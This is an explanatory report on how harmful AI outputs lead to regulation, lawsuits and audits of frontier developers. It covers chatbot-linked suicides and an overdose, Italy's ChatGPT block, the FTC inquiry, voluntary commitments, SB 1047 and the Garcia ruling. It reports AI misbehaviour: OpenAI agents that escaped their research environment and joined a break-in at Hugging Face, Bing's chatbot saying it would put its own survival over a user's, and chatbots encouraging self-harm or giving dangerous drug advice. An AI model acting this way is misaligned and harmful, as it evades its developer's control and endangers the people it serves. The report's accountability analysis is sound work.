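# How harmful AI outputs lead to regulation, lawsuits and outside checks on frontier AI developers

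## Harmful outputs, how they become known, and who can act on them

An AI model's output is anything it produces, such as text, an image or, when it has access to software tools, an action on another computer. An output is harmful if it injures someone or creates a serious risk of injury. Over the past decade, harmful outputs have led to investigations, lawsuits and new laws. Many of these concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. US state laws define a frontier developer as one that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and put extra duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

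Harmful outputs vary widely. A teenager discusses suicide with a chatbot for weeks, and the chatbot goes along with the teenager's plan. A user uploads a photograph of a classmate to an image model and gets back a realistic nude picture of her. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks through software tools with little or no human direction at each step, breaks into someone else's computer system.

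By September 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had spoken with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a lawsuit alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had guided a teenager to suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which should have stayed inside the company's research environment, took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days in July. This is an example of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer does not stop it in time.

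Official definitions differ on which of these events count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares several. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes any alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts only harm that has happened, including violations of rights. Under the European Union's AI Act, one death is enough for a "serious incident". California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". California limits this term to four narrow kinds of incident, some tied to catastrophic risk (a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident). A suicide after a chatbot conversation fits the European definition but probably none of California's four kinds.

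### How an output becomes known

A disclosure is the event that makes a harmful output known outside the company, whoever reveals it. Each route of disclosure gives access to a different part of the evidence and lets a different person decide what becomes public.

The earliest evidence of harm is often a saved conversation. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died of an overdose in May 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take the prescription drug Xanax for nausea from kratom, an herbal product with opioid-like effects, and that the two drugs and alcohol killed him. Android Authority reported that ChatGPT listed a low dose of Xanax among his best options for the nausea but also warned him in the same session against adding alcohol. The parents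 allege that it never mentioned the risk of death. OpenAI does not accept that ChatGPT was responsible. A saved conversation shows in detail what ChatGPT told one user, but not how many others got the same answer or what the company knew. The family and its lawyers also choose which passages to present, at least until the company produces others.

Journalists can compare many such cases and interview employees, and their editors decide which stories run. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student*, credits the news site SFGate with the first report of Nelson's death, in January 2026, about four months before his parents sued.

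Outside testers pose as users to measure how often a model gives dangerous answers to a fixed set of questions, which a single conversation can't show. But a test doesn't prove that anyone was hurt, and because the testers choose the questions, a developer can object that real people would never ask them.

Leaks from employees can reveal more about what happens inside a company, such as a warning that managers overruled or the results of a test the company never published. But the leaker chooses the documents, and readers seldom see the rest. Leakers and journalists often work together. For example, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a state lawsuit against OpenAI, relies on a *New Yorker* article that drew on interviews with more than a hundred people with first-hand knowledge of Altman's conduct.

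The developer's own reports include the system card, which is published with a model and describes its tests and safeguards, and the safety framework, which explains how the developer assesses severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. The developer may also publish an account of a particular incident. Only the developer can count cases across all its users, and its counts can be far higher than the number of cases reported publicly. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but estimated that the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Six of the twelve concerned individual people and three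 were outside tests. Presumably almost the whole total comes from the other three, which are composite accounts that include a statement OpenAI chose to make about its own users. When reports stay inside the developer, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, outsiders can neither analyse them nor hold the company accountable.

Lawsuits and government demands take away some of a company's choice about what to disclose. In court discovery, each side has to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, and a judge settles disputes about how much they must disclose. Evidence from one case can then be used in another. In May 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read entries from a private diary to a jury in Elon Musk's case against the company, and within weeks Florida's lawyers were quoting the diary in the state's own case. An attorney general can also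 issue a subpoena, an official order to produce documents or testimony, before suing anybody. The government chooses what to ask for, but the company still controls how it answers until a court intervenes. In response to California's subpoenas, OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state complains that the rest of the response was mostly blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

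Public archives have the same biases as these routes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children. Every case came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none includes a child's own account. Slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce an event that anyone reports. Rising totals are also hard to interpret, because they reflect growth in use and press interest as well as the frequency of harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. Its sample excludes OpenAI, which did not have to file, even though OpenAI has more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Google's parent, Alphabet.

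### Who can act

Six means of accountability recur in the history of AI harms. They differ most in whether anybody can force the company to answer.

| Means | Who starts it | What it can compel | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone with evidence | Nothing | Lost trust and customers, pressure to change |
| Regulatory investigation | An agency | Documents, testimony, written answers | Nothing by itself; a case may follow |
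| Duty to report | A legislature creates it; the developer files | An account of listed events by a deadline | Penalties for failing to report |
| Audit | The developer, or a law or settlement that requires one | Whatever access the contract or law grants | Nothing directly; others can act on the findings |
| Private lawsuit | The injured person or the family | Discovery, once the case is under way | Damages, sometimes a court order |
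| State lawsuit | An attorney general | Subpoenas beforehand, discovery afterwards | Civil penalties, repayment, court orders |

In an audit, an independent party examines whether a developer's safety claims are true or whether it has met its legal duties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal investigator of consumer harm. It can issue a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena but can also require written answers to questions (FTC, 2025). It can also order companies to supply information for a general study without accusing them of wrongdoing. Its investigations are usually secret until it files a complaint, and it must go to court to obtain civil penalties.

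Most state attorneys general have similar powers to demand evidence before they sue, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Consumer Protection* (2021). Few private plaintiffs can do that. But an attorney general acts for the state. The association's *Consumer Protection 101* notes that attorneys general can seek repayment for consumers without being any individual consumer's lawyer.

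### The legal claims

Negligence is carelessness that causes injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four elements: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, the defendant breached that duty, the plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognises, and the breach caused the injury directly enough. Defendants are ordinarily liable only for injuries they could reasonably anticipate.

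In a product liability claim, the injured person has to prove that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the seller was careless. The defect can be in the design, or it can be a missing warning. Courts have to decide whether a chatbot's answers are part of a "product", and whether there is a defence based on free speech or on Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

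A consumer protection claim, often brought by a state, is a claim that a company treated the public unfairly or deceptively. Under the FTC's definitions, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Florida's statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation.

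Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety, and a court can order the defendant to end it. The doctrine is old, and its limits are flexible. Bonta argues that OpenAI is creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, because this could endanger critical infrastructure and institutions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

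Plaintiffs usually plead several of these claims together, since a judge may reject some. Florida's complaint has ten counts, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Four are consumer protection claims, while negligence and product liability account for two each. In the last two, the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of fraudulently misrepresenting its product.

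Federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law, which can eliminate a state claim altogether. Congress can preempt state law expressly. Courts can also find that preemption is implied, either because nobody could obey both laws or because the state law frustrates the federal one. They start from a presumption against preemption, as the National Association of Attorneys General explains. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient's claim over a drug's warning label stand even though the federal drug regulator had approved the label. In November 2025, a coalition of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a proposal to preempt state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

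### One dangerous answer, followed through

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of a sedative he can take on top of a painkiller. The chatbot gives a dose that is dangerous in combination. He takes it and survives with brain damage, and his sister finds the conversation on his phone. This case is invented but similar to Nelson's.

The sister sends the conversation to a newspaper. A reporter asks the chatbot the same question thirty times and gets a dangerous figure in five answers. The company changes the model within days of the story. That change may protect people sooner than anything else that follows, but neither the sister nor the reporter can make the company reveal how many other people received such an answer.

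The FTC can demand, for example, the number of users who asked about mixing drugs, their complaints, and the tests staff ran before release. The sister would probably not hear about the demand, and the company would pay nothing unless the agency then brought a case.

A duty to report helps little in this case. One man's injury from bad advice is not on California's list of reportable incidents. The European definition includes serious harm to a person's health, so a report could be due if the AI Act's reporting rules cover the chatbot. The report would go to an authority, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act does not require such reports to be shared with the public.

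An auditor with access to the model and its records could find out whether five in thirty was typical and whether the company had done the medical testing it advertised. But auditors examine only what their terms cover, and an audit confined to a safety framework focused on severe risks might not cover questions about painkillers.

The man can sue for negligence, by proving that a careful developer would have prevented the answer, or for product liability, by proving that the design was defective or a warning was missing. Causation will be the hard part of both claims, because the company will argue that he ignored a warning, had taken something else, or would have done it anyway. His lawyers could use discovery to get the test results. If he wins, he receives money and perhaps more. According to Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT’s Advice Led to Son’s Overdose Death*, Nelson's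 family wants damages and a pause of ChatGPT Health, a feature for medical help. A settlement could end the case before the public saw much of the evidence.

The attorney general of the man's state perhaps has an easier case, because the state can bring a deception claim without proving what injured him. The claim depends on whether the company led reasonable consumers to trust the chatbot about medicines when it was unreliable. Florida makes a similar argument and reproduces social media posts in which OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for managing health care. Penalties for each violation add up quickly when a product has millions of users. A public nuisance claim would be hard to support with one overdose but easier with several hundred. If Congress had meanwhile preempted state law on chatbots, both the man's suit and the state's might fail before anyone heard the evidence, depending on the statute's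 wording.

### Why some disclosures move legislators

The sister's story might also reach a legislature. Political scientists call an event that pushes a problem up the agenda a focusing event, a term John Kingdon coined in 1984. In Kingdon's account, problems, ready-made proposals and the political mood develop mostly independently. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the brief "policy windows" in which they converge. A crisis can open such a window, and advocates who have already drafted a bill are best placed to use it.

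Thomas Birkland, who studied oil spills, earthquakes and nuclear accidents, tightened the definition. He calls an event a potential focusing event if it is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible harm to a definable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He includes the word "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much an event will change. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, counts the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as a success because it broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also draw attention but seldom change policy, because the issue is divisive and each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. Single events tend not to open windows for policy change, though accumulated experience does so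 more often.

Chatbot deaths fit Birkland's definition poorly. Nelson died in May 2025, but the public didn't learn of it until January 2026, so any suddenness came from the disclosure rather than the death. Cases like his also accumulate one at a time. The Hugging Face attack fits the definition better because OpenAI announced it on 21 July 2026, the same month it happened.

Even then, people dispute what the event means. Birkland (1998) observed in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a disaster. Whether anyone could have foreseen the event matters a great deal because, as DeLeo and colleagues explain, calling it unforeseeable lets those responsible blame chance. California's lawyers dismissed talk of "rogue" AI and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the state seemed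 to be singling out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

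## First scandals, voluntary promises and a vetoed bill, 2016 to 2024

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter. Within a day it was posting messages that praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and insulted women. Some users had set out to provoke it, partly by exploiting a function that made it repeat whatever they typed. Tay's posts were public, so the problem came to light without a leak or a lawsuit. Microsoft took Tay offline after about sixteen hours and apologised that week.

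In February 2023 Microsoft let a limited group of users try a new chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, and long conversations with it sometimes turned hostile. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published some of its confidential instructions, that it would probably choose its own survival over his. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Both men published what they had seen. The day after Roose's account appeared, Microsoft capped conversations at five exchanges, a limit it began to relax within days.

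No law required either fix, and Microsoft alone decided when the problem was solved. Publicity brought quick fixes in these cases because the outputs were embarrassing, easy to show to others and easy to stop.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT and later loses its fine

The first regulator to restrict ChatGPT acted after a data leak. On 20 March 2023, a bug exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry on its own initiative after reading press reports, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March, it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. This made Italy the first European country to block the chatbot, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Italian watchdog puts short-term block on ChatGPT* (2023).

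The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It made four complaints in its announcement, which appears in Verlag Dr. Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023). OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data, and it seemed to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. The other two complaints were about outputs. ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, and because it had no age check, it could give children unsuitable answers. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done in response, or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide yearly turnover.

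On 12 April the authority published its terms for lifting the order. Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* lists them. By 30 April, OpenAI had to do the following:

- explain its data processing to users before they signed up, and ask them to declare that they were adults;
- stop citing a contract with users as its legal basis for training, and rely on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest";
- let anyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, correct false personal information that it generated, or have the information erased if correction was technically impossible;
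- let non-users object to the use of their data.

The Garante gave OpenAI deadlines of 15 May for a public information campaign and 30 September for a working age-verification system. DW reported that ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April with clearer notices and new opt-out rights. The block had lasted about a month. The Garante could set conditions because it could keep ChatGPT out of the Italian market until OpenAI met them, a power that the journalists who exposed Bing's replies did not have.

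The penalty took far longer. The Garante brought formal charges in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to it, had trained ChatGPT on personal data before identifying a legal basis, had informed users poorly, had no system for checking ages and had not run the information campaign as ordered. The Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, and said it had taken OpenAI's cooperation into account when setting the fine (Garante privacy, 2024). OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue for the period, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

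The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office takes the lead on the company's cross-border data processing. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main EU office on 15 February 2024, twenty days after the Italian charges. The court held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland at that point (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

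The Garante had tried to divide the case, sending Ireland the violations that were still continuing and keeping those that had ended before the company's Irish office counted as its main office. It relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates EU privacy regulators. The opinion described its subject as "mainly" continuing violations. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". In her reading, a case has to move whenever the company gains a main office before the first authority has made its final decision.

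Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish authority can take up the allegations. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) presumes that it will. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the ruling, doubts that it can, since Ireland had no connection with conduct that ended before the company opened its Irish office. If that is right, a company could release a product across Europe, open an office there once investigations started, and leave no authority able to punish what it did at launch. The commentary gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU office. The objection is serious because the court explained why Italy lost its power but not how Ireland gained it. National authorities can still take urgent provisional measures, though, and the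 provisional order of March 2023 led to changes in ChatGPT, while the fine did not.

### The FTC asks OpenAI about false statements

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records in July 2023. The public learned of it only because *The Washington Post* obtained and published a partly redacted copy on 13 July. The demand contained 49 questions and requests for 17 classes of documents, according to *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Mintz.

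The FTC was investigating two possible violations of Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. One concerned privacy and data security, including the same March leak that had prompted the Italian inquiry. The other concerned harm to consumers from what ChatGPT wrote about them. The FTC asked what OpenAI had done about its products' capacity to "generate statements about real individuals that are false, misleading, or disparaging", according to The Star's *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023). It also asked how the company handled complaints about such statements, how it tested products before launch, and whether it treated public figures differently from other people.

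The FTC was applying an old law, Section 5, to a new target. It had already used Section 5 against Facebook over privacy, and against the drug company Eli Lilly for allegedly disclosing the email addresses of more than 600 people who took Prozac. Some in Congress nevertheless thought the agency was overreaching. A letter of 11 September to its chair, Lina Khan, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), objected that Congress had never explicitly authorised the FTC to police AI. The FTC and three other federal bodies had said that April that existing law already covered automated systems.

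The inquiry seems to have produced no public fine or consent decree (a settlement that a company agrees to follow). Outsiders cannot tell whether the agency found nothing wrong, lost interest or obtained changes quietly. Italy, by contrast, published its conditions and deadlines, so anyone could check whether OpenAI had met them.

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of voluntary commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023, eight days after the FTC's demand became public. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the eight commitments, which were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

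Two of the promises dealt with safety before release. Companies would have insiders and outsiders red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave, with attention to weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and social harms such as bias. They would also share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another. Two more dealt with security. Companies would protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, and reward outsiders for reporting flaws. In the remaining four, companies promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish each model's abilities and limits, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change.

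The July text covered only models more powerful than any on the market at the time, so it did not apply to the version of ChatGPT that people were using. It also contained no penalties, no means of monitoring, and no statement of how much testing would be enough.

To check whether the companies had kept their promises, Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the White House's wording. A company earned a point for an indicator if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average score was 53%.

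| Company | Signed | Overall score | Red-teaming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | 100% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | 100% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% | 67% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | 33% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | 33% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% | 0% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% | 67% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% | 0% |
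| Palantir | September 2023 | 47% | 0% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% | 33% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 40% | 33% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% | 0% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% | 0% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% | 33% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% | 0% |

The paper's text gives both Palantir and Scale AI 37%, but its tables give them higher scores. This report uses the table scores, since only they produce the paper's reported average. The inconsistency over Palantir also affects the weakest area, the security of model weights, for which the paper gives averages of both 17% and 23%. With either average, at least ten of the sixteen companies had published nothing that earned a point in that area.

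The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that made no audio or images automatically got full marks. The eight that did averaged 84%. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing about it, perhaps for good security reasons, would score zero. Scores could also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Because nobody scored the companies before July 2023, the study can't show that the promises changed anything. The six top scorers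 all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, and may already have been doing this work. The study does show that, for nearly half of what the companies promised, the public could not confirm that they had followed through, well over a year after most of the promises were made.

### SB 1047

California's legislature tried to make such promises legally binding. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, and aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) summarises SB 1047's main duties.

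The bill would have required a developer to write and implement a safety and security protocol, a plan for preventing critical harms, before it began to train a model. Most testing happens once a model exists, but the drafters wanted precautions earlier because someone could steal a dangerous model, or lose control of it, before release.

The developer also had to be able to shut the model down promptly. In the final text, this requirement covered training and the copies the developer controlled, but not copies that others had downloaded.

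Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and add reasonable safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

**Audits and oversight.** From 2026, an outside auditor would check each year whether the developer was complying. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would oversee the field. Developers could black out trade secrets in their published safety plans, but the attorney general would see the full versions, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

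The bill would have let the attorney general sue over violations and ask a court to order a developer to comply. Large penalties would have applied only if a violation had caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

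Supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the technology behind current AI. Wiener argued that the bill mostly required the largest companies to do the testing they had already promised. On this view, a law was needed in case some companies didn't mean their promises, and it would place little burden on those that did. Supporters also argued that lawsuits after the fact are a poor remedy for a catastrophe, because the dead cannot be compensated and the damage might exceed what any developer could pay. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, concluded after the August amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

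The opposition was much larger, with 165 companies and organisations on record against the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress, not a single state, should regulate risks to national security. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned of damage to open models, which university researchers depend on and whose weights anyone can download and alter. A developer cannot recall such a model or supervise everyone who modifies it, so the safest choice under the bill might have been not to publish it. Many opponents also thought the evidence of catastrophic risk was too weak to justify legal duties.

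That last objection was hard to answer in 2024. The harms people had seen, such as abusive posts, leaked conversations and false statements about individuals, were far below the bill's threshold. In Birkland's terms, supporters had no focusing event. They were asking legislators to act on a forecast, while the companies opposing them could describe the costs of compliance in detail.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It selected them by cost and size, and he feared this would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. It also ignored how people used a model, so a large one would face strict rules even for trivial tasks. He wanted rules that were based on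 empirical study of AI systems and could keep pace with the technology.

Newsom had a point about small models, but lowering the threshold to include them would also have covered the start-ups and university laboratories that opponents most wanted to protect. Rules based on how a model is used would have missed other dangers, since a model can be stolen or escape control before anyone uses it. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their report. It relied mainly on disclosure and kept the 10²⁶ threshold, and Newsom signed it that September.

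## Courts begin to decide whether chatbot output is a product, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies in a Florida federal court over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She relied mostly on existing product liability rules, such as those used against the makers of cars and household goods, and Judge Anne Conway had to decide whether they cover chatbots.

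### What Garcia alleged

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised the complaint's account of how Character.AI began. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were Google engineers working on a chatbot model called LaMDA. In 2021 Google refused to release it, citing safety and fairness policies, and some employees worried that users would read too much meaning into its text. The two men left that November and founded Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, came out about a year later. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal to license its model to Google, which rehired both founders.

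Users of the app talk to "characters", many of them modelled on celebrities or fictional people. The characters stutter, write "uhm" and often insist that they are human. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over.

Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some conversations were romantic or sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character Daenerys Targaryen and felt he had fallen in love with her. He withdrew from his family, quit the basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and thought social media was the cause. His parents took his phone away on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys character what would happen if he came home to her right now. The character asked him to. Moments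 later he took his own life.

### The ruling of May 2025

The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they support a plausible legal claim. On 21 May 2025 Conway let all but one of Garcia's claims go ahead.

| Claim | Result | Conway's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Went ahead in part | The app's design features can count as a product, but the ideas it expresses cannot |
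| Negligence | Went ahead | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Failure to warn | Went ahead | Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers |
| Breach of a Florida law against simulated sexual acts shown online to under-16s | Went ahead | Neither side had properly argued whether the chats met the definition |
| Unfair and deceptive practices | Went ahead | Characters claimed to be real people, and Sewell allegedly believed it |
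| Unjust enrichment | Went ahead | The company took Sewell's fees and personal data, perhaps without a fair return |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | There was no physical contact, and the conduct was aimed at Sewell, not his mother |

Google argued that it could not be liable for an app it had neither made nor distributed. Conway accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component if it had contributed a model and taken a substantial part in building it into the app. Conway also accepted that Google could be liable for helping Character Technologies if it actually knew the app was defective. Garcia pointed to the employees' warnings about LaMDA as evidence that Google knew.

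In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that the first theory could make any developer liable for whatever other companies build on its model. Developers might respond by refusing to let anybody build on their models. The order is narrower than he fears, because Conway said that merely using technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not make Google a component maker. But a developer that works closely with a business customer would still have reason to worry about liability.

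The ruling left every factual dispute open. Discovery might have shown, for example, that Google dealt with its employees' concerns before the founders left, which Goldman thinks could have changed the result. Once both sides have gathered their evidence, defendants can ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, and a jury can still reject a claim that survives. A trial judge's ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

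An appeals court could have given a more authoritative answer. But a defendant has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* by FIRE, a free speech organisation. FIRE urged Conway to allow one, as did the digital rights groups CDT and EFF in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

Garcia instead agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The defendants also settled four other cases. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes agreements "in principle". The court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen the case (JURIST,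 *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). In late February the settlement was still pending, and a law firm was fighting for a share of the fees (Law360, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*).

### Product or service

If a chatbot is a product, an injured user can win a lawsuit without proving that its maker was careless. Classic examples of products are cars, water heaters and chairs, and courts have usually refused to extend the category to ideas and words. When parents blamed the game *Dungeons & Dragons* or a violent video game for a death, judges held that the games' stories were not products, even if the box or disc that contained them was.

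Conway applied that distinction to Character.AI, citing a Florida case in which a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft had hit someone, allegedly because the Lyft app distracted him. The court in that case had treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how it worked, not about any idea it expressed. Conway likewise allowed Garcia to sue over Character.AI's design but not over its ideas or expressions.

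In this ruling, Conway answered the product question only for design features, and only on the assumption that the facts Garcia alleged were true. Lawyers have read the ruling in two conflicting ways, and neither is quite right. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls it a "game-changer" that treated the language model itself as a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says the product question stayed open.

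Goldman thinks the split is nonsense because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app says. This seems wrong for some features. A missing button for reporting a dangerous conversation is a design fault whatever the conversation was about. His objection is much stronger for a character that writes "uhm" and claims to be human, since that behaviour is a design choice that consists entirely of words. Most of what makes a chatbot dangerous is behaviour of this kind.

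The question is now before a California court. In February 2026 a judge there brought together a group of lawsuits against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Murphy, 2026), including *Raine v. OpenAI*, another case about a teenager's suicide. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", which would be decisive if the court agreed. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have typically viewed software as a service, so precedent favors OpenAI. But the classification would settle only the product claims, because a company can also injure someone by providing a service negligently. Conway's reasoning on negligence didn't depend on calling the app a product.

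### Defects and warnings

A plaintiff can prove a design defect in two main ways. One is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, as the Raine family argues about ChatGPT. The other is to show that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost.

Garcia complained that Character.AI did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters act human. She had to connect each of these flaws to Sewell's death, even if it looks easy to fix. An age check alone would not have kept him out, because he was 14 and the app was open to 12-year-olds. It could have helped only if the company had also treated teenagers differently, for instance by blocking sexual role-play. The characters' human manner is more closely connected to his death, but it also attracts many users, and a jury would have to weigh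 their enjoyment against the danger to a few.

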